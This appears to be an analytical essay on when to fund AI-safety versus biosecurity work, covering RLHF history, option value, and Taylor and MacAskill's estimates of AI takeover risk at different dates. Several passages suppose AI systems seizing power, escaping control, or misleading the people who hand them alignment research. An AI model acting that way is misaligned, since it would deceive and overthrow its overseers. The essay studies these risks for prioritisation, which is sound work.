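In the mid-2010s the most impressive AI systems used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. They could master the board game Go but couldn't predict what people wanted. Many researchers hoped to solve this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour so that an AI system can pursue those goals. In a later version, the assistance game, a person and a robot work together towards a goal that only the person knows.

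*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, by Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extended this to people who are still learning what they want, such as someone who has never tasted durian. The paper went online in January 2019, the month before OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2. Lawrence Chan reports in a retrospective, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, that no one in AI safety has really built on it. Assistance games were too hard to apply to large models, and Chan thinks the theory was not very fruitful either. By 2022 the standard method was much cruder. Developers trained one model to predict which answers people would prefer, then used its predictions to reward another.

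Some of the work did last. Chan says that certain problems researchers noticed in inverse reinforcement learning turned out to be real problems for language models too. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* also lists recent papers in the area, so research on the approach continues. But the 2019 paper's specific result was mostly wasted. Chan thinks the paper mainly affected its own first author, who learned how to do and present research and later published at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

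#### Theory that may have needed more time

From 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to study AI alignment, concentrated on a more abstract subject, agent foundations. This is a mathematical theory of how any goal-directed system would reason and make decisions. In a comment on Richard Ngo's series *What just happened?*, an early contributor to the theory sees little connection between it and the AI systems companies are now developing. Others in the discussion defend the theory as long-term science and compare it to expected utility theory, which changed how people think about decisions.

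In 2017 MIRI moved to research that involved more engineering. By December 2020 its leaders thought this effort had "largely failed", and according to MIRI (2024), the organization began moving away from alignment research at about the same time. It now focuses mainly on policy and public communication. MIRI doubts that technical research will succeed in time unless governments slow AI development.

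This failure could count against Ord's penalty as easily as for it. MIRI started too early to know what to study if its theory was irrelevant to the AI systems that companies later built, but too late or with too few people if the theory was necessary and needed decades of work. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and noted that great conceptual advances have often come suddenly. Because so little work was done, the failure is weak evidence about what a larger effort could have achieved.

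#### Human feedback

The most widely adopted early method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. His team had its first success in 2017. He also tried the method with language models that year, but the results did not look promising enough to pursue on a larger scale. By 2019 the models were better, and OpenAI researchers had a working version. The company later used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

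RLHF probably carried over to later systems because it required few assumptions about how AI systems would work internally. It assumed that people could judge what a system did and that the system could learn from their judgements. Christiano had also argued that developers might build AGI with methods similar to their existing ones. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that events have vindicated this view, so careful researchers could foresee some of what mattered.

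Even so, the early work on RLHF lost value in ways Ord had described. Christiano says someone was always going to develop RLHF. He thought starting early was worthwhile partly because researchers could then begin sooner on harder methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their claims. He expected debate to become interesting with one of the smaller models in the GPT-3 family, but was wrong by a factor of about 100. Ngo judges that the harder methods never really arrived. Christiano finds one argument against the work's impact especially compelling: his team could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods better suited to small models.

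RLHF also made other early research less useful. According to Christiano, much of the older alignment work was necessary only if training with human feedback would need an impractical number of human judgements, which turned out not to be the case.

#### Early work that does harm

Early research could also bring the danger closer, a possibility Ord's list leaves out. Ngo argues that alignment researchers did this by helping OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic build more capable models. As evidence that RLHF made models more useful, he cites an OpenAI test in which people preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to answers from a model more than 100 times as large.

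People disagree about how much this mattered. Christiano guesses that his own work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days, and the release of ChatGPT by one to four weeks. Oliver Habryka, who thinks RLHF was essential to ChatGPT's success, put the effect of ChatGPT at 8 to 16 weeks. Even Habryka's figure is small compared with the years people have spent on alignment, but it means that some early work may have done more harm than good.

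#### How growth turned out

Early recruiting may also deserve only part of the credit for the field's growth. Interest in practical alignment research surged from 2020, but *Diary of a Doomer* attributes this to the usefulness of alignment methods for language models rather than to curiosity or fear of catastrophe. *AI in 2025*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an explosion of interest since the release of ChatGPT and reports that more than 300 people attended its alignment workshop in December 2025. Many of these researchers would probably have entered the field without early recruiting, so some of that recruiting produced growth that would have happened anyway.

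General resources can also go to purposes their founders would have opposed. Ngo's complaint is largely that a community that set out to advance safety faster than AI's abilities gained money, talent and influence, then used much of these to build stronger AI. Ord had warned that rapid growth might change a movement's values, but he did not lower his estimate of the benefits to account for this.

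Many of these judgements come from people assessing their own work or that of former colleagues, and none compares a full sample of early projects with later ones. They support the claim that specific research often loses most of its value, but they can't show whether it keeps a tenth of that value or a third. Some of the judgements may also change. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) describes a researcher who left AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, but it concludes that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. If current methods fail, researchers may return to older ideas. Ngo already hopes that agent foundations will help align systems built from neural networks.

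### When a clear view is not enough

Knowing more about the earlier risk helps only if people can use the knowledge. Suppose biologists knew which virus an attacker would release in three years, but needed ten years to make a vaccine. More vaccine research would target the right virus but still come too late. Unless masks or better ventilation could protect people, a less certain project on loss of control might achieve more.

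A danger that is easy to see also attracts more people, so any particular piece of work on it is more likely to be something others would have done anyway. Suppose research on the attack has a 90% chance of addressing the right problem, but only a 20% chance of being something nobody else would do. On average, it then keeps 18% of its value. If research on loss of control has a 40% chance of addressing the right problem and a 50% chance of being something nobody else would do, it keeps 20%. In this invented example, work on the attack has no advantage, even though the attack is easier to foresee.

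Not understanding a later risk well is also a reason to study it. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) points out that clear evidence about how hard alignment is would change what society should do. If it were about as hard as the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, governments and companies could afford to solve it and should spend far more on it. If it were close to impossible, the evidence would support a pause in AI development. Research that could tell these cases apart is a form of course setting, so it is more valuable if done early.

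Early work that helps researchers choose the right approach could bring a large gain, because it affects everyone who works on the problem afterwards. Suppose researchers will spend 1,000 years of labour on one of two approaches to controlling AI, only one of which can work. If a study that takes 20 researcher-years raises their chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 60%, it adds 100 researcher-years of useful work on average, five times the labour it took.

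Researchers may not be able to learn much about a risk while it is still distant. Christiano expects the great majority of effective safety work to happen once AI systems are much closer to posing a risk, because people can't study the most important failures directly until then. He still defends building simple methods early, partly because testing them shows which of the feared problems are real. These tests can redirect later research even if nobody uses the methods. An early attempt to solve one particular version of the problem is less likely to be useful, because it depends on advanced AI taking the form researchers expected.

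## Which work can wait and which cannot?

If people will understand loss of control better in a few years, a funder has a reason to leave some decisions about it until then. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. Economists first worked it out for forests and roads, where it is usually a reason to wait. When the irreversible event is a catastrophe, it can be a reason to act at once.

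### Keeping a choice open

In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered whether to build a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace every uncertain value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't particularly dislike risk. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs is a reason to restrict it in some important cases.

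*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the simplest version of the argument, which has two periods. In the first, someone who owns a forest can develop the land or leave it alone. Before the second, they will learn what the forest is worth, but they can't undo any development that has already happened.

Suppose developing the forest now would earn 3 in the first period and 10 in the second. If it is left standing, the forest earns nothing in the first period and is equally likely to be worth 18 or nothing in the second, an average of 9. An owner who relies on averages will develop now, for a total of 13. An owner who waits can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 18 and develop the land for 10 if it doesn't, which comes to 14 on average. Waiting is better, even though the forest is worth less on average than the development.

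**option value = average of the better choice − better of the two averages**

Here this is 14 − 10 = 4. It is never negative, because someone who learns which choice is better before choosing can do at least as well as someone who has to choose in advance.

According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, waiting has this benefit only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible, and people will learn something in the meantime. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay often reduces an action's benefits gradually and sometimes means missing the only chance to act. Reversibility is also a matter of degree, since some effects fade by themselves and people can undo others if they try.

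Option value may also matter less than getting the basic estimates right. The OECD chapter describes research on Costa Rican forests that found option value justified some additional conservation, but ordinary questions about what the forests were worth mattered considerably more. Something similar is likely for AI, where estimates of how much a year's work would achieve can differ by a factor of ten or more.

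### When nobody can undo the catastrophe

In the forest example, the owner takes the irreversible step, but a catastrophe may also become irreversible because people fail to act. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, call this the "sin of omission" and study it using a polluted lake. If the pollution goes on too long, the trout may never return, even after the water is clean. People who control the pollution now and later learn that the lake was in no danger can start polluting again, but people who wait and learn that it was in danger can't bring back the trout.

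Fisher and Hanemann define a critical period as one in which, if people don't act, it will never be worth acting afterwards, whatever they learn. Option value therefore favours acting, because only people who acted can use later information to decide whether to continue.

Suppose an attack would cost £100 billion, and the only defence takes two years to build, at £6 billion a year. There is a 10% chance that someone is planning the attack, and investigators will know in a year. The government could start building now and stop if the threat turned out to be false. That would cost £6 billion this year and, on average, £0.6 billion next year, well below the expected loss of £10 billion. If the government had to commit to both years now, the defence would cost £12 billion and would not be worth starting.

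Option value favours whichever AI danger is in its critical period. Irreversibility alone does not favour the earlier danger, because both could do permanent harm. An attack three years away is in its critical period now if the defences take three years to build. For loss of control 15 years away, the critical period has begun only for work that needs nearly all 15 years.

Otherwise, loss of control looks more like what Fisher and Hanemann call delayed irreversibility, in which people who do nothing now still have some time to act. Information that arrives in that time is useful whether or not they have already started, so option value could favour starting or waiting. Fisher and Hanemann suspect option value will usually favour protection, but say only case studies can settle this.

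Spending labour on either danger is irreversible too. The OECD chapter describes the same conflict in climate policy, where governments can't recover what they spend on preventing warming but can't reverse the warming either. An existential AI catastrophe would be a much greater loss than wasted labour, because people who waste labour can still try again.

#### Learning from the danger itself

In these models, people learn the same things whatever they decide. Fisher and Hanemann note that if people learn more by leaving a danger alone, the case for acting is weaker. This matters for AI because researchers learn a lot about AI systems by building them.

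*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that people learn about by developing it and by waiting. Development teaches them faster but can't be reversed, so going slowly now preserves the option of stopping later if the technology proves too dangerous. The paper concludes that, in hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had since taught people much about the benefits and dangers without causing significant harm. That judgment dates from June 2026, the month before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

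People also learned from the break-in, and they could recover from the harm it did. They can learn from a danger this way only if it first appears in a form they survive. Learning from early incidents therefore works better for misuse, where limited attacks may come first, than for a loss of control that comes without warning.

### Two units of work

The order of work can matter even without new information. Suppose that one unit of work is available now and another will be available in a few years, too late to help against the attack. A unit spent now saves 2 if it goes to the attack and 3 if it goes to loss of control, where the numbers could be hundredths of a percent of V.

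The second unit has to go to loss of control. It saves 5 if no work has been done there yet, because people will understand the danger better by then, and 3 if the first unit has already covered the easiest part. Using both units on loss of control saves 3 + 3, or 6. Using the first on the attack saves 2 + 5, or 7, even though that unit alone would save more on loss of control.

Postponing work on loss of control loses less than it seems to. The planner gives up the 3 that the first unit would have saved, but the second unit then saves 5 instead of 3. The net loss is only 1, which is less than the 2 saved by working on the attack.

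Now suppose the second unit still saves 5 if the first was spent preparing for it, but only 1 otherwise. Working on the attack first then saves only 3, while spending both units on loss of control saves 8.

| Effect of early work on loss of control | Attack first | Loss of control both times |
|---|---|---|
| It uses up the easiest part of the later work | 2 + 5 = 7 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| It makes no difference to the later work | 2 + 5 = 7 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
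| The later work needs it | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 + 5 = 8 |

The best order depends on whether early work on the later risk replaces work that people would otherwise do later or makes that work more effective. Early work with serial depth belongs in the last row, because each stage has to wait for the one before. A planner unsure whether the first or the last row applies should start with loss of control if there is more than a one in six chance that the last row applies.

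Finding out which row applies would be valuable. At exactly one in six, either order saves about 6.3 on average, but a planner who knew which row applied could save about 7.2. So part of the first unit could usefully go to a quick study of which work needs an early start.

These totals assume that the second unit arrives in time. If there is a 50% chance that it does, the two orders in the first row tie at 4.5. If the chance is lower, the planner should work on loss of control now. The case for leaving loss of control until later therefore depends on a forecast that somebody will be able to do the work then.

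### Questions that can wait for more researchers

*Which questions can't we punt?*, a 2026 essay on which questions can't be postponed, makes such a forecast about research on AI strategy, meaning what governments, companies and others should do as AI becomes more powerful. Today's researchers can't answer all the questions, but the essay predicts that AI and growing public interest will eventually provide far more research capacity. Extra research done today could then be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it helps with decisions people have to make before that capacity arrives, or makes the capacity arrive sooner or work better.

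The essay calls this a "just-in-time" approach. The early period ends a month or two after the capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times today's level. Its rough guess is that this will happen in five years, with a range of about 1.5 to 15. An extra unit of work is worth a hundredth as much after a hundredfold increase in the total, by Cotton-Barratt's 1/x rule.

The essay therefore recommends that researchers concentrate on questions such as how AI will affect institutions in the next few years, which checks on power will stop working, and which early choices will be hard to reverse. For later problems, including the alignment of superintelligent AI, they should assume a question can wait unless they find a specific reason that it can't. For example, designing laws for living alongside superintelligent AI agents could wait, but laws for managing weaker systems might be needed soon.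 The essay still recommends some low-effort work on postponed questions, in case postponing them was a mistake.

This argument for putting the biological attack before loss of control is weaker than it first appears. The essay leaves open whether severe biological risks will arise in the early period. It also prioritizes the possibility that misaligned AI could be dangerous before superintelligence, and the work of building systems safe enough to trust with later work. So some research on loss of control is urgent, and some research on biological attacks may be able to wait.

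The argument also requires that AI capable of useful research arrive some time before AI that people could lose control of. The essay generally assumes that progress will be fairly continuous, so smaller transformations come before larger ones. If AI researchers were five years away and loss of control were 15 years away, people would have ten years to use the AI researchers' help. If the same system could do excellent research and escape human control, people might have no time to use its help first.

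#### If the help comes late

The critic who raised the most detailed objection in the discussion of the essay accepts the reasoning but doubts that anyone can be so confident about the extra capacity. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a question will receive more than 100 times as much work before people need the answer, and a 50% chance that it will receive almost no extra work. Research on it today would lose nearly all its value in the first case and none in the second, so its expected value would fall by about half. It would fall to about a tenth only if the chance of the first case reached 90%.

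| Chance of 100 times more work in time | Share of today's value that remains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | About 51% |
| 90% | About 11% |
| 99% | About 2% |

A researcher's best project on a later problem is often more than twice as good as their best project on an earlier one. In that case, a 50% chance of help shouldn't make them switch. With logarithmic returns, a community should do about half as much work on a question with a 50% chance of help as on an equally important one with no chance of help, and about a tenth as much when the chance is 90%, which is much more than a brief first look.

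The help could come too late for several reasons. The first company with AI researchers might not use them for this work, and outsiders might have no access to them. AI might improve more slowly at philosophical and conceptual work than at engineering. People might also need answers earlier than expected, since a government can take years to accept a new idea.

In the same discussion, the other side replied that a chance above 90% is sometimes reasonable. For example, people before the industrial revolution could have predicted that the world would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon. The objector agreed that this could be true of some questions, though not many. Both sides also agreed that researchers could try to make timely help more likely. If the work matters only when no help comes, researchers should design it for that situation, in which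 people may have more or less influence than usual.

Another comment pointed out that some preparation takes more than thinking. A million AI researchers might quickly decide where to put sensors that detect new diseases, but people would still have to make and install them. Building coalitions also takes time. This favours early work on defending against the attack if physical defences are the bottleneck, and early work on loss of control if laws or international agreements are.

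### Handing unfinished research to AI

Under the just-in-time argument, most later questions belong in the first row of the table, where early work replaces work that would happen anyway. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 LessWrong post, describes one way early work could instead make later work more effective.

The post argues that alignment research that would take people decades to finish by themselves can still be useful if powerful AI is only a few years away, because AIs could take over the unfinished work. What people had already understood would help them tell the AIs what to pursue and judge whether the AIs were succeeding. Without that understanding, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about which research mattered. The post applies this mainly to agent foundations and decision theory, since methods for controlling or interpreting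 current models may be useful soon anyway.

The two arguments overlap more than their titles suggest. *Which questions can't we punt?* also gives high priority to basic concepts, because AI might learn to do research within an existing set of ideas before it can devise better ones. It adds that some questions about how very different kinds of beings could live together may need so much sequential thinking that people should begin now. Both arguments would support trying to define what it means for an AI system to be under human control, but they would conflict over a long technical project to align a superintelligence whose design nobody knows.

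One commenter on the 2025 post accepted that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. Theory takes time away from policy work and from work on the safety of existing systems. If the theory is wrong, it could also mislead AI researchers. The commenter also suspected some motivated reasoning, since theorists have an interest in believing that their work will still matter.

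A second group of objections concerns who will direct the AI researchers. One commenter thought companies would pursue only research that their leaders respected, so theorists should make their work credible to those leaders now. Another replied that outsiders could use publicly available models. Others doubted that this would last, because companies might keep the best models or most of their computing power for themselves. If progress became fast enough, even a model 90 days behind the best might be much less capable.

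The most serious objection is that AI systems might be untrustworthy before they are useful. If people hand alignment research to systems that pursue other aims, those systems could do poor work or mislead them. Early research on how to check an AI's work would therefore help people use trustworthy systems well, and might help them notice untrustworthy ones. Research that people can't check is much less suitable to hand over to AI, however much progress people have already made on it.

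Sometimes the best early contribution is to collect data. A commenter on the post points out that research on ageing depends on observing slow changes over many years, and no amount of intelligence can later produce measurements that nobody took. Records of how AI systems behave in real use could also be impossible to recreate, because companies may retire old models or delete the records. A large programming project, however, may be worth postponing if AI will soon make programming much easier.

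#### How much better later research has to be

Better tools alone do not justify waiting to do safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing AI development for this research now with pausing for the same length of time later, with development following the same pattern after either pause. One advantage of waiting is that stronger models could make each month of research more productive. Later findings also have less time to become outdated as AI changes.

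The later pause leaves people with less protection in the meantime. It is better only if the extra protection it provides afterwards exceeds the protection lost before it plus any increase in risk during the pause itself. If research is equally productive at both dates and its results never become outdated, it is best to learn first.

Suppose an early pause would remove 4 units of risk before the date of the later pause and 10 afterwards. If the risk during the two pauses was the same, the later pause would have to remove at least 14 units afterwards to match it. Research that is 20% more productive would not be enough, but research twice as productive would be. The more risk there is in the near future, the greater the improvement has to be.

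The paper's comparison leaves out delays in research and the possibility that safety research also makes AI more capable. It concerns a pause across AI development, so a charity can't use it directly to choose which danger to fund. But the same test applies to a charity that plans to save its money for better tools. The charity has to count the risks its money could have reduced while it waited.

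### Changing plans later

Someone who does not know when AI will become dangerous can often prepare for an early date first and change plans if that date passes safely. Suppose a funder expects loss of control around 2029 and pays only for projects that finish by then. If 2029 passes safely, the funder can still begin a ten-year project. But if the funder had begun the ten-year project in 2026 and the danger did come in 2029, the project would be unfinished.

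This asymmetry is a form of option value, and favours starting with quick projects. But that reasoning fails for work that nobody can speed up at the end. Treaties, new research fields and social movements may need many years, so a funder who always prepares for a date three years away may never start any of them. If the danger then arrives in 2041, the funder will have had time for a ten-year project but won't have its results when they would have been most useful, and may not get them at all.

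Ord gives examples of what can grow in such a period. Giving What We Can, a group whose members pledge to donate part of their income, started in 2009 and now has more than 10,000 members. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord chose these successes and was involved in one of them, so they can't show how often long projects work. Still, he guesses that if a person's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would remain their best option about half the time after they accounted for AI timelines.

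People and tools prepared for one danger can be harder to use against a different danger than against the same danger at a later date. A project to prevent an early loss of control of AI may produce tools and trained people that remain useful if the danger comes later. But an expert in vaccine manufacturing can't easily become an expert in AI alignment once the danger of a biological attack has passed. A funder who plans to deal with the attack first and loss of control afterwards should therefore check which people and tools will be available for the second task.

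A small early effort on loss of control can make the switch easier. If a charity spends 90% of its money on protection against the attack and the rest on training a few alignment researchers, those researchers could teach others when more money becomes available. The charity gives up a little protection against the attack to be able to switch in time. How large the early effort should be depends on how long training takes and how quickly the charity might need to expand that effort.

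### Waiting to be certain

Option value can easily become an excuse for doing nothing. Ord warns that people can't wait to act until they know when transformative AI will arrive, because they probably won't know until it is upon them. By then they could manage only "knee-jerk" responses, which are among the least effective.

Ord compares a government in this position to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. If experts give a 20% chance of an eruption next year, the mayor can't ignore the risk just because they also think the volcano may stay quiet. The mayor might reasonably postpone an expensive evacuation while waiting for better instruments, but should prepare the roads and shelters it would need.

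Waiting makes sense when people can say what they expect to learn, when they expect to learn it, and what they could still do afterwards. A funder might wait six months for a study of whether a safety method works, if the method would then take a year to adopt and the danger is at least several years away. Waiting for experts to agree on when loss of control would happen does not meet these conditions, because they may agree only after the chance to prevent it has passed.

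## Is a catastrophe that comes sooner easier to influence?

In the examples so far, loss of control was a known number of years away. Nobody actually knows the date, so people who want to prevent loss of control also have to decide which possible date to prepare for. A less likely date may deserve more preparation than the most likely one if the same effort would do more good in that case. Leverage is how much good a given effort would do if AI arrived at a given date, regardless of how likely that date is.

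**value of preparing for a date = chance of that date × leverage at that date**

People often argue that leverage is highest if AI arrives soon, because few others will have had time to help and the danger will be greater. Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill questioned this in a note on short timelines that they wrote for the research organisation Forethought in January 2026. They focused on AI takeover, a loss of control in which AI systems seize power from people.

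### Three dates for one takeover

Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates by which AI might do all the research and development needed to improve AI: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

If powerful AI arrives by 2027, one of today's leading American companies will probably build it first, in a world much like the present one. Better software alone could then improve AI very quickly, and one company or government might gain a decisive advantage. By 2035, China might be ahead, especially if it can make its own advanced chips, and governments would have had about a decade to get used to AI at its present level. By 2045, the United States and China would be about equally likely to lead.

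They also expect AI to improve more slowly after the later dates. If each advance is hard to make, AI takes longer both to reach full automation and to go beyond it. A later surge would also more likely depend on building chip factories, which takes longer than improving software. Institutions would therefore have more warning, and people might have time to use trustworthy AI systems to help control stronger ones.

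The note distinguishes two ways to do good. People can make takeover less likely, or they can improve the future if takeover doesn't happen, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to stage a coup.

**takeover impact = cut in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover**

**trajectory impact = improvement in that future × chance of avoiding takeover**

Arguments about leverage usually consider only the first factor in each product. But preventing a takeover in 2027 achieves less if a dictator takes power later anyway, just as in the survival product, preventing the biological attack achieved less when loss of control was still to come.

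### What a saved future would be worth

To compare the dates, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without takeover, on a scale where takeover scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best one, and that four conditions must hold for humanity to reach one of them. Each probability below assumes no takeover and that the conditions above it hold. The figures in each cell are for 2027, 2035 and 2045.

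| Condition | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls almost everything | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a war or engineered pandemic, ruins the future | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Enough power goes to people with good enough values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Those people reflect well and bargain well with others | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
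| **Value of the future** | **0.21, 0.27, 0.14** | **0.044, 0.068, 0.043** |

The last row is the product of the others, though Taylor's percentages for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16.

Both authors think 2035 is the best of the three dates, and Taylor's estimates for the first condition help explain why. For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does, which makes about 19%. China has a 10% chance of gaining the advantage, after which power would have about a 50% chance of ending up in very few hands. That adds 5%, for a total of 24%. For 2035, the total is only about 20%. By 2045, the American part falls to about 2%, because the world is better prepared for coups and the United States is less likely to be ahead, but the Chinese part rises to 25%, for a total of about 27%. Someone who thought Chinese leadership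 no more dangerous than American leadership would see much less reason to prefer 2035 to 2045.

The second condition includes the earlier risk, a biological attack. If advanced AI takes longer to arrive, there are more years in which somebody could make a devastating weapon before AI can help prevent it. Neither author thinks this matters much, since the chance of avoiding such catastrophes falls by only two or three percentage points between 2027 and 2045. MacAskill expects them to reduce the future's value by about 3%, half through extinction and half because survivors might take a worse course.

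#### The 29% and 54% rule

On Taylor's estimates, a future without takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 (0.27 ÷ 0.21). On MacAskill's, it is worth 1.54 times as much. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore have more leverage in 2027 only if they could cut it by more than 1.29 points then, or 1.54 points using MacAskill's estimates. To have more leverage in 2045 than in 2035, they would need to cut the risk by 93% more in 2045 on Taylor's published figures (about 75% more if the 2045 value is 0.16), or 58% more on MacAskill's.

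This rule covers only leverage, so people can act on it alone only if the dates are equally likely. If they aren't, the threshold changes in proportion to their relative likelihood. The table shows how large the cut in risk has to be in 2027, as a multiple of the cut the same person could make in 2035.

| Chance of the 2027 scenario | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| One-third that of 2035 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
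| Equal to that of 2035 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Twice that of 2035 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The authors have little confidence in their estimates. They describe the note as rough, and Taylor calls several of the probabilities "illegible guesses". Both first thought that later dates would probably lead to better futures, because early ones seemed so chaotic. They became much less sure once they considered how China's position might improve. They say 2027 could easily have come out best if they had made the estimates on another day. They think the method matters more than the numbers, and that people should consider what a saved future would be worth as well as their chance of saving it.

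Taylor's figures are three to five times MacAskill's, mostly because MacAskill thinks very few people have values that would lead to a near-best future. That difference cancels out when each compares one date with another. The ratios between dates depend heavily on the last two conditions, which are the vaguest. Without them, the advantage of 2035 over 2027 falls to 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill. People who would be about equally happy with any future free of catastrophe and extreme dictatorship can therefore mostly ignore this adjustment and choose between the dates by how much risk they could remove at each.

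### Why researchers and funders might prepare for different dates

Taylor and MacAskill think takeover is probably more likely if AI arrives early, which leaves more risk to remove. Governments and other funders will also have done less about it by then. But a later date gives people time to build up money, staff and knowledge, which affect how much risk they can remove. The effective altruism community has grown by roughly 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six.

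Researchers and policymakers who already understand the field can start work at once, so Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that these people could exceed the 29% or 54% threshold and should focus on short timelines. But funders could hardly make good use of tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027, because starting organisations and training researchers takes time. By 2035 they would have more projects to support, and might be able to pay for AI workers, which they could copy instead of recruiting one by one. Taylor and MacAskill therefore advise funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035.

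When the note gave this advice, researchers had 23 months until the end of 2027. They now have less than 13, so a project aimed at that date has to produce results much faster. Experienced researchers may still manage this, but a funder who wants to create a new organisation has even less chance of doing so in time.

#### Improving the future after a safe transition

For trajectory impact, the note tentatively favours dates around 2045, mainly because humanity is more likely to avoid takeover if it has longer to prepare. If the chance of avoiding it were 60% in 2027 and 80% in 2045 (invented figures), the same improvement to the future would be worth a third more at the later date.

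Taylor and MacAskill mention one serious reason for doubt. Today's AI systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, which may make it unusually easy to train them to act on human values. Systems built later by another method might be harder to align, even with more years of safety research.

They also don't know whether people could do more to improve the future later. Researchers would understand the problems better by then, since experts have publicly analysed some of them, including AI-assisted coups, in depth only in the past few years. But many safety researchers now work at the leading AI companies or know people there. They would probably have less influence over a project run by a government, and less still if the leading developers were in China.

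The best type of work also depends on when AI arrives. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if it arrives soon. Recruiting school pupils helps mainly if it arrives late. So does supporting candidates for junior political offices, because they need years to reach more powerful ones.

### Whether a more dangerous world offers more leverage

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the main reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines*, and he differs from Ord on leverage. He agrees that people should allow for a wide range of dates, but thinks most people should focus on early ones. He argues that the problem is more neglected now, and that people can aim their work more precisely at a world that has changed less. They may also think more clearly about a concrete, nearby danger. Early arrival is also riskier, which he believes gives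 most kinds of work more leverage.

The last reason is less obvious than it looks, because a very dangerous world may be one in which little can help. The relationship between preparation and success may follow an S-shaped curve, as in Cook and Corlouer's model. If the curve is logistic, the most common kind, and p is the chance of success, then

**gain from a little more preparation ∝ p × (1 − p)**

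Extra preparation reduces the risk most when success and failure are equally likely. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% at an early date and 90% at a late one, the products of the chances of success and failure are 0.24 and 0.09, so the same extra preparation reduces the risk 2.7 times as much at the early date. That is enough to pass either of Forethought's thresholds. If the chances are instead 5% and 40%, the products are 0.0475 and 0.24, and the same preparation reduces the risk five times as much at the late date.

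Optimists about AI may therefore have more reason than pessimists to prepare for early arrival. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney notes that someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely overall may expect most catastrophes in the unusually early cases. For instance, if takeover has a 40% chance in the earliest fifth of cases and a 10% chance in the rest, half of all takeovers happen in that earliest fifth. Delaney adds that someone who thinks catastrophe very likely may see a real chance of success only if AI takes a long time to arrive, and so may do best to prepare for that.

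Delaney thinks the reasons for focusing on early dates are somewhat stronger, and suggests preparing for the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. On Ord's figures, this would be in the early 2030s. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic. In principle, people should add up the effects of their work over every possible date, and those who work at leading AI companies should prepare for earlier dates than students should, even if they all agree about the probabilities.

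Greenblatt adds that work aimed at short timelines remains useful if AI takes longer, whereas work aimed at long timelines transfers less well if AI arrives early. A commenter doubted that work aimed at short timelines is so harmless, because AI companies also cite the possibility of early arrival to justify building more powerful models. This is a fair objection to some work done in the name of safety, but it hardly applies to testing models or improving safeguards without making AI more capable.

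The objection Greenblatt is most sympathetic to is close to Forethought's position. The objection is that a large share of the work should go to improving the future after takeover has been avoided, and that this work has more leverage later. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but is very uncertain about both.

### Hedging across dates

Ord would have more people prepare for later arrival. In his view, governments and academics do far too little to hedge against early arrival, but people who already work on AI risk may do too much. He suspects some have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date, though he admits he can't see everything they are working on.

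Ord's five-year book project keeps about 80% of its value despite the chance of early arrival, so a quick project would have to be at least 80% as good as the book to be the better choice. But this comparison leaves out leverage. Ord accepts that work done now may be worth more because the field is still neglected, and he thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

Ord kept this view in his July interview with Wiblin. His median was still 2038, though he said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. He accepted that a five-year project might lose as much as half its expected value, but argued it would still be worth doing if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative. He warned against choosing a project just to avoid feeling foolish if AI arrived before it was finished.

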